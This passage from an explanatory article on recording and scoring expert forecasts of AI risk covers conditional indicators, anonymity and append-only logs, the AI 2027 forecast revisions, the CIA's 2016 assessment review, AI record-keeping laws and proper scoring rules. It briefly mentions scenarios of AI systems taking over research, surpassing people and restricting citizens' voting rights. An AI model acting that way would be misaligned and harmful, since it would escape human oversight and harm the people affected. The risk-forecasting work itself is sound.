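E4 then estimates the probability that a qualifying team succeeds. If E4 says 0.3 and twenty teams qualify, about six should succeed. Eight successes would be consistent with 0.3, but fourteen would be strong evidence that it was too low.

Some teams might have succeeded in the extra five days without help, so the organisers should give other failed teams the same extra time without AI. Even then, the exercise would test hired testers on a replica rather than criminals attacking the real utility. E4 has to answer the new question from scratch and may well give a different number. The risk model still needs a figure for real attacks, so someone has to judge how far the exercise's results apply to them.

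### Indicators and conditional questions

No exercise can settle whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. What forecasters can do is look for nearer events that would change their estimate, and ask how likely the harm is if each one occurs. For a harm *H* and an indicator *I*, the answers must fit together:

*P*(*H*) = *P*(*I*) × *P*(*H* if *I*) + *P*(not *I*) × *P*(*H* if not *I*)

E4's written reasons already suggest an indicator, which is whether a model can manage without a map of the network. Suppose E4 gives a 20% chance that an independent laboratory will report by 30 June 2027 that Model M can do this, and puts AI's chance of getting a group across at 0.6 if the report appears and 0.225 if it doesn't. These answers match the original estimate, because 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.225 = 0.3. In July 2027 the regulator will know which number to use. The utility fails at 0.6 but passes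 at 0.225, which gives a yearly chance of 0.45%.

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) to find indicators for extinction. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, then named plausible earlier events that would substantially change it. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events that shows how much each one raises or lowers the probability of the final outcome.

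Most interviewees described events too vaguely to score, so a separate team wrote the questions. They drafted several versions of each, looked for cases where a version would give the wrong answer, and adjusted thresholds that made the answer nearly certain. One of the 75 questions asks whether AI systems will seriously restrict people's rights in some country by 2030. Several outcomes would count as a yes, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

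The team then measured each question's "value of information", which is how far a forecaster expects the answer to move their estimate of extinction risk. A question scores low if forecasters are almost certain of the answer, even if the opposite answer would change their estimate a lot. Eight superforecasters rated 13 of the new questions and ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Nine of the new questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average.

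The best new question would remove, on average, only about 6% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction, and the best popular one less than 0.3%. The panel was small, and some high scores came from one person with a strong opinion. For every question, at least one respondent expected to learn little or nothing. More fundamentally, the measure shows which events would change these people's minds, but not whether they would be right to change them.

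Indicators can also show where a disagreement lies. In August 2025, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, reporting a pilot study it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that "effective compute" would grow at least as many times over in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. Effective compute accounts for both larger computers and better algorithms by measuring how much more computing the older methods would have needed to match a newer model.

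The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups then assumed that AI systems had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. METR concludes that observing how AI does on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement on this question. Both groups thought that seeing AI beat humans at day-long research tasks would reveal little, since many of them already expected it by 2027.

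METR also asked about extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every such event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A large difference remained even when they assumed that AI progress had accelerated threefold or tenfold. In their written reasons, experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general intelligence, but superforecasters were split on this. With so few participants, a few different answers could change the medians substantially. The acceleration question would also be hard to score, because it relies on a theoretical panel of experts to compare the economic value of different models, and someone would have to convene a real panel to do this.

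### When the indicator resolves but the risk stays a judgment

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants didn't expect this indicator to resolve until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025.

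Anyone who applied the conditional answer mechanically would have multiplied the risk by five. However, METR (2026) notes in a post about a later trial that it remained unclear whether novices could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025, randomly assigning 153 novices to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Three core tasks stood in for reconstructing a virus. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

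For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. Their median forecast for the group with language models was 27%, about five times too high. Three months after the first survey, 65 of them, now knowing the result, re-estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

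The trial's result on the indicator was clear and far from what the forecasters had expected, but it could not show how much they should change their estimate of harm. They did consider such trials relevant. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, they put the outbreak risk at 0.7%, though that figure is also a judgment.

The two studies can be compared only roughly, because the panels had different members and the second also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The second panel's first median was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's baseline, even though AI had by then passed the virology test that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. This doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it is a good reason to ask experts again once an indicator resolves, instead of inferring the new risk from their old answers.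 McCaslin and colleagues suggest following up in this way to see whether forecasters update as they said they would. That would test whether people know what would change their minds, but not the indicator's link to harm.

Outcomes can also be used to test the link when there are many similar cases. If regulators ran the map test at several hundred utilities, they could later compare break-ins at the utilities where the AI model passed with break-ins at those where it failed. This method wouldn't work for extinction, because there is only one case and no one would survive to score it.

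### Do probabilities suggest knowledge that nobody has?

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. For example, if you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might estimate the chance of rolling a star as 1/3. But you can be certain of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence supports a chance of at least 1/6. Since only two sides are known to be blank, up to four could have stars, so the chance could be as high as 4/6.

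Lohn calls the 1/6 *Belief* and the 4/6 *Plausibility*. An expert can express both with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and Lohn calculates probability as *C* / (*C* + *N*). A policymaker told that there is a 25% chance of extinction could then be hearing from an expert who thinks they know the odds, [0.25, 0.75, 0], or from one who admits to knowing almost nothing, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. This objection to using probability alone is strongest for unprecedented harms. Lohn accepts that probability often suits break-ins to computer systems, which are common enough for statistics.

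A scorer can check some parts of such an answer against outcomes. The scorer can convert the three numbers into a probability and score it like any other, but both 25% answers would get the same score, so the admission of ignorance would make no difference. The probability also depends on which conversion the scorer chooses. If the scorer split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, the second answer would become almost 50%.

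For a large group of similar questions, a scorer could instead check whether the share of events that happened lies between Belief and Plausibility. But an expert who always claims total ignorance gives a range from 0 to 1 and can never be wrong, so the score would have to penalise wide ranges. Lohn also warns that Belief and Plausibility may no longer bound a probability after an analyst combines judgments from experts who conflict. If an expert is asked only how strong the evidence is, no outcome can show that the answer was wrong, so another expert would have to examine the evidence. ODNI's levels of confidence have the same problem, although a scorer could check whether judgments made with high confidence turn out to be more accurate.

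A common reply is that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid making a guess. A regulator who lets the utility operate under the 1% rule is acting as if the yearly chance were below 1%, even if nobody writes that down. Murray and colleagues add that numbers make wrong predictions easier to spot. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, its makers know they should review it, but a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. Numbers also let people compare a risk with a legal limit and see where they disagree with each other.

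Lohn's alternative also has a precision problem, because its results depend on how the experts' judgments are combined. If one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and 85% certain that it won't happen, and another is 20% and 80% certain, one standard way of combining them gives a Belief and a Plausibility of 4.2% each. Another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls such varied results an important shortcoming, and says that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are attempts "to quantify the unknowable". The brief's main aim is to help people think and talk about risk more clearly, and accuracy is secondary.

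The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities and also to ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. That seems right, and it adds little work. E4 would still answer 0.3, which could be scored against the result of the exercise on the replica. If E4 also said there was hardly any evidence either way, the regulator would have a reason to wait for the exercise before deciding.

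## Storing names, dissents and revisions

The utility's record lists its expert as "E4 (name on file)", and somebody has to decide who may see the name. Roger Cooke is a mathematician who developed a method of weighting experts by their accuracy. In *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, he and Goossens set out a principle of *scrutability*, which requires that all data, including the experts' names and answers, be open to peer review and that competent reviewers be able to reproduce the results. Cooke treats this as a condition any method must meet to count as scientific.

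A record can be open to reviewers without being public. Cooke and Goossens describe 45 expert panels, with 521 experts and more than 67,000 judgments, and offer the data to other researchers only in anonymised form. Published studies likewise tend to list the experts separately from their answers, so readers know who took part but not who gave which number.

Readers can learn a lot from individual answers even when the experts aren't named. In the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021), Cooke recalls that a 1975 US study of reactor safety published all its experts' raw answers. The answers differed enormously, which an average would have hidden. The differences made people ask how to combine the answers and how to tell whether the result was any good.

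### Four ways to handle names

| Arrangement | Candour | Conflicts of interest | Later scoring | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attribution: each answer appears beside a name | Weakest when an employer or client may dislike the answer | Anyone can look for them | Anyone can score the expert | Highest for the expert |
| Coded identity: answers appear under a code, and a custodian holds the key | Good if experts trust the custodian | The custodian can check them and publish a summary | Possible across studies if the expert keeps one code | A court may order the custodian to hand over the key |
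| Named panel, unlinked answers | Good, but weak if the panel is tiny or unanimous | Readers can check the panel, but not whether a conflicted member gave the extreme answer | Only for the panel, unless the organisers keep the links | Critics may blame every member for the result |
| Full anonymity: nobody keeps the names | Strongest | Nobody can check them | Only for the panel | Lowest |

The column on candour is based on reasoning about incentives, and naming experts can make their answers more or less candid. If E4's name appears beside a high number, a utility that might hire E4's firm may resent it, so E4 may understate the danger. But if the answer is anonymous, E4 could exaggerate the danger to win business, or answer carelessly, without consequences.

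The experts' legal exposure is easy to overlook. If the utility passes and attackers then cut off a city's power, customers who sue may ask the court for the panel's names. A custodian can promise to oppose the request, but shouldn't promise that the court will refuse it. Agreeing in advance to pay the experts' legal costs is probably more dependable than secrecy.

US intelligence is an extreme example of what can follow a contested judgment. In *Ex-CIA Director John Brennan Sues Trump Admin Over Probe Into Russiagate*, a post on a conservative blog, Welborn (2026) reports that Brennan sued over investigations connected with a 2016 assessment discussed below. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and withdrawn security clearances are teaching intelligence staff to keep quiet. Few AI forecasters face anything like this, though someone who works for an AI developer could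 reasonably worry about their job.

For most AI risk estimates, a coded identity looks like the best compromise. The custodian of the key should have no stake in the result and arrange for someone to take over the key if it closes. A code gives little protection in a small field. A colleague might recognise E4 from "eleven years of responding to break-ins at power and water companies", so the public version should be vaguer.

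Sometimes it is enough to hide names for a while. When the US Senate's intelligence committee asked outside researchers to analyse Russian social media campaigns, the teams did not know who else was taking part. DiResta, who led one of the teams, explains in *Retconning 'Russiagate'* (2025) that this protected the reports from groupthink. The teams were later named on their reports. An elicitation can also hide experts from each other until they have given their final answers.

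### Why full anonymity rules out a track record

Suppose two anonymous experts answer two questions, and on each question one says 90% and the other says 10%. The first event happens and the second doesn't. One expert may have been close both times and the other badly wrong both times, or one may have said 90% twice and the other 10% twice, so that each was close once. The stored answers are identical in both cases, so nobody can work out from them which case occurred.

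If the record omits names, there are (*n*!)^(*m* − 1) ways to match up the answers of *n* experts across *m* questions. For nine experts and two questions, that is 362,880. The panel can still have a track record, because its average doesn't depend on who gave which answer.

Organisers can track an expert's record without a name if the expert keeps the same code in every study. A code that lasts for one session is enough to test experts on questions with known answers and weight them within that study. But if E4 becomes "Expert 2" in the next study and nobody records the link, the expert's earlier results can't be combined with the later ones. An expert with a bad record would also have a reason to ask for a new code, so the custodian of the codes should issue only one per person.

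### Who sees what

Jackson and colleagues argue that progress in AI risk modelling depends partly on "transparent and tiered disclosure", meaning that different readers get different amounts of detail. For the utility, the tiers might look like this:

| Reader | Access |
|---|---|
| The public | The question, every answer under its code, dates, dissents, and reasons without identifying or dangerous details |
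| Approved reviewers | Full reasons, evidence, declared interests and earlier versions |
| The regulator and its auditor | All of this, plus the names |

Besides names, the record needs to protect details such as the utility's 2025 security test, which would be useful to an attacker. Developers such as Anthropic redact similar details from their own risk reports. Each tier of the record should mark where something is missing and give the general reason, so that readers don't mistake the public version for the full record.

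### Adding a version instead of overwriting one

An analyst who replaces 0.3 with 0.6 in a spreadsheet erases the old judgment. In an *append-only* log, nobody edits or deletes an entry. Every change, even the correction of a typing error, is a new entry that points back to the old one.

Each new entry needs a reason, and it helps to sort the reasons into types:

- new evidence about the same question
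- a correction of a mistake, such as a misreading
- a change of mind without new evidence, for instance after discussion
- a changed question

Changed questions cause the most trouble, because an expert's answer to the new version can look like a change of mind. When a question has to change, the analyst should give it a new number and ask the expert both versions on the same day. The expert then has the same evidence for both, so any difference between the answers comes from the change in the question.

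Suppose that in April 2027 a developer releases Model N, which is stronger than Model M, and that a laboratory tests both on whether they can manage without a map of the network. E4's log might then read as follows:

| Entry | Date | Question | E4's answer | Type of change | Reason | Utility's yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 October 2026 | Q1: help from Model M | 0.45 | First answer | Assumed the group had a map | Not used |
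| 2 | 21 October 2026 | Q1 | 0.30 | Discussion | Groups usually have no map | 0.6% |
| 3 | 10 May 2027 | Q1 | 0.40 | New evidence | Model M managed without a map in 4 of 10 tests | 0.8% |
| 4 | 10 May 2027 | Q2: help from Model N | 0.60 | Changed question | Model N managed in 9 of 10 tests | 1.2% |

The final number has doubled, and the utility now breaks the regulator's 1% limit. New evidence about Model M accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.3 rise in E4's answer, and that alone would have left the utility under the limit. The other 0.2 comes from asking about a different model. The log keeps 0.30 and 0.40 as answers to Q1, so E4 can't later claim to have said 0.60 from the start.

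The log also needs a rule for when to ask again. For E4, the triggers should include new models, new kinds of attack, the test result that E4 named in advance, and any change in E4's employment. A maximum age for each answer, say six months, would cover changes that nobody thought to list. If a trigger fires and E4 sees no reason to change the answer, that should be logged too, because an unchanged number may otherwise mean that nobody reviewed it.

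### Proving that a judgment existed

An organisation that controls its own log can rewrite it, so outsiders may suspect that it has. The organisation can guard against this suspicion, without publishing the log, by using a *cryptographic hash*. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is always 64 characters long for SHA-256, a common hash function. The same file always gives the same string, changing one comma gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string.

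For E4's judgment, the procedure would be:

1. E4 writes the question, the answer and the reasons in a file.
2. E4's computer adds a long random number to the file.
3. The computer calculates the hash of the whole file.
4. E4 sends only the hash to a time-stamping service, which attaches the time and signs both digitally.
5. When secrecy is no longer necessary, E4 releases the file. Anyone can calculate its hash, compare it with the stamped one and check the service's signature.

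The random number matters because judgments are easy to guess. Without it, if E4 always used the same form, an outsider could fill it in with every probability from 0.00 to 1.00, hash all 101 versions and see which one matched. With a 128-bit random number, the outsider would have to try up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ numbers for each probability.

To protect a whole log, each entry's hash can include the one before it:

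*h*ₙ = SHA-256(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Altering entry 2 changes every later hash. The organisation could still hide the change by recalculating the whole chain, so it should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside.

A timestamped hash proves that a particular file existed by a particular time. It doesn't show who wrote the file, which takes a digital signature from the author, and even a signature can't show that the author believed the number or had read the evidence. The biggest loophole is selection. E4 could timestamp three files containing 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and later release whichever looked best. The remedy is a public register that gives each expert one numbered slot per question and shows any slot the expert never opened, though hashes still can't reveal a judgment that was never logged.

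The stamp is useless if E4 loses the file or its random number, and saving a document in a new format usually changes its hash. Hash functions also become less secure over time. In 2017, researchers made two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. A record that has to last decades needs new stamps from newer functions before the old ones fail.

Web archives are a simpler alternative for public forecasts, but a copy only records the wording on the date it was made. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, grades forecasts he published in March 2025 and links to an archived copy from February 2026. That copy alone can't show whether the wording changed in the first eleven months.

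### How the AI 2027 forecasts changed

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. They have since revised their forecasts in public several times. The table gives median dates for "AGI", which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The entries up to January 2026 come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's own history of those changes.

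| Date | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland: probably faster progress than expected |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: mainly colleagues' work on the gap between benchmarks and full automation. Lifland: a new forecasting model |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than the scenario. Lifland: early results from a newer model |
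| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Lifland: the finished model, with adjustments |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years sooner | About 1.5 years sooner | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly sooner | Slightly sooner | New methods and evidence |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range for all the authors) | Same range | Mainly a METR report on faster progress at Anthropic |

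The early part of this history has gaps because nobody kept a log. The group couldn't find any numerical forecasts by Kokotajlo from before 2018. It worked out his 2018 median of about 2070 from a 30% chance he had given for 2040. Lifland moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 and can't remember exactly why. The group deserves credit for saying so, since it could easily have supplied a plausible reason afterwards.

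Some reasons for revising an estimate are easier to check than others. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a switch to a newer version of METR's data on how long a coding task AI systems can complete. Anyone can rerun the forecast with that change. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the task length AI would have to handle before it could replace programmers, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. An outsider can record that reason but can't do much to test it.

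A good record also helps when people misreport a forecast. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the forecasters now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". The AI Futures Project objected that several such stories had compared an old *mode*, the single most likely year, with a newer median or model result. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median falls later than its mode.

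In November 2025, the authors added a dated note to the scenario explaining that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which one of them posted when the scenario launched, had already reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and that others on the team had later ones, so the later medians were not made up after the fact.

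The August 2026 revision changed the question being forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that their supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention. They hadn't thought much about it, and some had assumed the opposite. They decided that all forecasts would now assume the fastest technically feasible pace, and edited the materials to match. This alone could make a date earlier without any news about AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the small change since April reflects evidence. An append-only record would keep the old wording next to the new.

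Any log should record whether experts had seen model results before choosing their numbers. In the same post, the authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs for their model, but Lifland had seen the output of a simpler version before choosing some of his.

The November revision shows why forecasters need to update when important evidence arrives, as well as on a schedule. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had planned quarterly updates, but the second-quarter one was delayed until mid-August. The next followed less than three months later because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they used METR's figures to calculate that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They store each forecast with its author's name and date, so they could check the result against Kokotajlo's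 August model. That model, the most aggressive of theirs, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They also changed the headline milestone. In April it was an AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its human programmers. In November it was an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers, which they now expect in 2027. The two headlines are therefore about different events. The right comparison for the November forecast is Kokotajlo's August forecast of a 50% chance of reaching the same milestone before 2029.

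### Why dissent belongs in the record

Suppose a second expert, E7, answers the question about Model N with 0.35, because the utility's control network uses old equipment that the model handled badly in tests. The yearly chance of an attack is 1.2% with E4's 0.60, so the utility fails, but 0.7% with E7's 0.35, so it passes. The average of the two answers, 0.475, gives 0.95%, and the utility narrowly passes. A regulator who sees only that figure won't learn that the utility fails on E4's estimate, or that a test on old equipment might resolve the disagreement.

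A minority may also turn out to be right, and nobody can find that out if the record keeps only the average. The entry for a dissent should contain the dissenter's estimate and reasons, the evidence behind them, and the majority's reply. An expert who distrusts the organisers can also keep a time-stamped hash of the dissent.

The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives each author's forecast separately, including disagreements with their shared model. For example, the model gave a 70% chance that AI would fully automate coding by January 2030, but Brendan Halstead thought this was overconfident and put the chance at 60%.

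### The CIA's review of its 2016 judgment

In December 2016 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) completed a joint assessment of Russia's interference in that year's presidential election. One of its judgments was that Vladimir Putin had "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgment, and the NSA had moderate confidence. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) examines how the agencies reached that judgment.

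The reviewers found that the main authors had less than a week to write the draft and less than two days to coordinate it with other agencies. The judgment about Putin's hopes depended heavily on one secret report, which most participants first saw at the only coordination meeting. The NSA and a few others were uneasy because there were few sources, nothing corroborated the report, and another interpretation was possible. The authors then separated this judgment from two better-supported ones so the NSA could give it a lower confidence level. The reviewers thought the NSA's level was right.

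That part of the system worked, since readers could see that one agency was less sure. But the assessment never developed the alternative interpretation. It also left out credible reports suggesting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won. In one case it cited the part of a report that supported its other judgments and omitted the part that conflicted with its judgment about Putin's preference.

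Other objections stayed inside the CIA. On 30 December, the two senior leaders of its centre for Russia wrote to Brennan, then the agency's director, asking him to remove the judgment, which they called weakly supported and unnecessary. They and other senior managers had also opposed using the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia, but the FBI's leaders insisted on it. The agencies summarised the dossier in an annex, with a disclaimer that they had not used it to reach their conclusions, but they also referred to it in the main text among the support for this judgment.

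Despite all this, the reviewers called the overall assessment "defensible" and much of its analysis robust. They could reconstruct the dispute more than eight years later because the emails had survived. The CIA had held no such review at the time because, according to staff, the subject was too politically sensitive.

The review has itself drawn criticism. According to Stars and Stripes (2025), John Ratcliffe, who ordered it as CIA director, had been a vocal Trump supporter in Congress with a history of challenging the Russia investigation. The CIA (2025) stressed that experienced career staff had done the work, but Ratcliffe announced the results by accusing former officials of manipulating intelligence to "get Trump". The Japan Times notes that he left out the finding that the assessment was defensible, which appears near the bottom of page seven of eight.

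DiResta argues that the reviewers criticised the process but never disputed the conclusion, and that later Senate investigations supported the conclusion. DiResta worked on one of those investigations and so has a stake in the argument, but the review's text supports the first point. The Contrarian's *Revisiting the Russia "hoax" was never about finding the truth*, an opinion piece, concedes that more time and analysts might have helped, but says short deadlines and senior involvement are common in intelligence work. From the other side, The Nebulator's *CIA tries to spin "Russiagate" treason* dismisses the review as far too mild.

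The reviewers criticise the exclusion of two agencies from the 2016 assessment, but they disclose on the first page that their own review gives only the CIA's perspective and that the CIA did not coordinate it with the other agencies. The FBI had no opportunity to record a dissent about its own part. The dated emails and the omitted reports are therefore better evidence than the reviewers' inferences about motive, such as their claim that Brennan preferred a consistent story to sound analysis.

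Labels like "high" and "moderate" also leave the size of the disagreement unclear. *Probability Judgments and Confidence Levels* (2024), a research paper published by ODNI, describes how inconsistently US agencies have applied them. If each agency had also given a probability, readers would know whether the NSA thought the judgment slightly less likely or simply less well supported.

When dissent is kept on record, opponents can quote it selectively. The CIA's Russia specialists warned that including the weak judgment would invite a politicised inquiry. But deleting their objections would not have prevented an inquiry, and it would have left later investigators to rely on people's memories.

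### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice goes furthest on record-keeping. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the text published in July 2025, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, including risk estimates and their justification. When they update the report, they must add a changelog with a version number, the date, and an explanation of what changed and why. They must keep descriptions of their model evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments so they can show them to the AI Office on request.

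California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, if they materially change it, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted information for five years. Jackson and colleagues note that SB 53, like the EU's code, largely leaves assessment methods undefined.

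New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep detailed records of their tests for as long as a model was in use, plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Summaries of the original bill may therefore be wrong about which records developers must now keep.

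None of these rules expressly requires a developer to record who supplied a probability or to keep dissenting experts' answers. The EU's phrase "key decisions" might cover some of this, depending on how the AI Office interprets it. The retention periods can also be too short for scoring. If a developer redacts a forecast about 2035 from a report published in 2026, California's five-year retention period will end in 2031, four years before anyone can check the forecast.

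## Scoring judgments against outcomes

After the exercise on the replica, the organisers can compare E4's 0.3 with what the testers achieved. They need a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty, and a badly chosen formula gives experts a reason to misstate what they believe.

The obvious penalty for a forecast is its distance from the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose E4 believes the chance is 0.3. If E4 reports 0.3, the penalty is 0.7 if the event happens and 0.3 if it doesn't, for an expected penalty of 0.42. If E4 reports 0 instead, the expected penalty is only 0.30. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, notes that people still commonly use this kind of linear score.

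Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, squared the distance instead in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Another option, the logarithmic score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gave to what happened. The table shows E4's average penalty under each rule if the true belief is 0.3.

| E4 states | Distance | Squared distance | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
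| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

With the last two rules, E4 does best by stating 0.3. For the squared distance, a line of algebra shows why. If a judge believes *q* and states *p*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The judge can't change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when the statement matches the belief.

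A scoring rule is *proper* if judges can minimize their expected penalty by stating their true belief, and *strictly proper* if that is the only way to minimize it. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the first clear statement of this idea to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. These rules guarantee that honesty is an optimal strategy only for judges who want a low average penalty. A tournament that pays only the winner encourages forecasters to gamble, because a cautious and honest forecaster rarely comes first.

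### Choosing a rule

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance over *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

where *o*ᵢ is 1 if event *i* happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect judge scores 0, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Some publications, such as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score. Anyone comparing published scores should check which version they have.

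According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The two rules can rank the same judges differently, however much data there is. Suppose attackers break into two of a hundred utilities. Judge A gave every utility a 0.01% chance of a break-in and Judge B gave every utility 5%. A has a slightly better Brier score than B (0.0200 against 0.0205), but a much worse average logarithmic score (0.184 against 0.110).

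A regulator would surely prefer B, who overstated the risk by a factor of 2.5, to A, who understated it by a factor of 200. The Brier score barely reflects A's mistake because the penalty for a missed event cannot exceed 1. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), a guide to scoring software, describes it as much harsher on overconfidence. One wrong forecast made with complete certainty gives an infinite penalty, and the judge's average then stays infinite whatever the other forecasts are. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* counts this as a drawback for training. For small risks with severe consequences, though, the logarithmic score still seems the better choice, as long as the organisers don't accept answers of exactly 0 or 1.

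Ranges need a different formula. If an expert gives a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and leaves a chance α that the truth lies outside them, the *interval score* is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance from the truth to the nearest limit, if the truth lies outside)

E4 gave a range of 0.15 to 0.55 with 80% confidence, so α is 0.2 and each unit of distance between the range and the outcome adds ten to the penalty. If six of twenty teams succeed in the exercise, the share is 0.30, which is inside the range, so the penalty is just the width, 0.40. If fourteen succeed, the share is 0.70 and the penalty is 0.40 + 10 × 0.15 = 1.90. A narrower range of 0.25 to 0.35 would receive a penalty of 0.10 in the first case and 3.60 in the second. The software guide describes a weighted version for several ranges, which separates the penalty for width from the penalties for ranges that are too high or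 too low.

This score is proper only if the expert gives the outcome the same chance of falling above the range as below it. The organisers should also set the confidence level, because under this formula an expert could usually expect a lower penalty by choosing a lower level. Murray and colleagues let experts choose any level from 50% to 100%. Cooke's method of weighting experts uses its own calibration score for ranges.

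### What a Brier score is made of

A single number doesn't show what a judge is good or bad at. Suppose E4 forecasts the results of exercises at ten utilities, with one team at each:

| Utility | E4's forecast | Did the team get across? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
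| 7 | 0.8 | No | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.8 | No | 0.64 |

The errors add up to 2.20, so the Brier score is 0.22. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains how to split such a score by comparing the judge's forecasts with two imaginary sets of forecasts.

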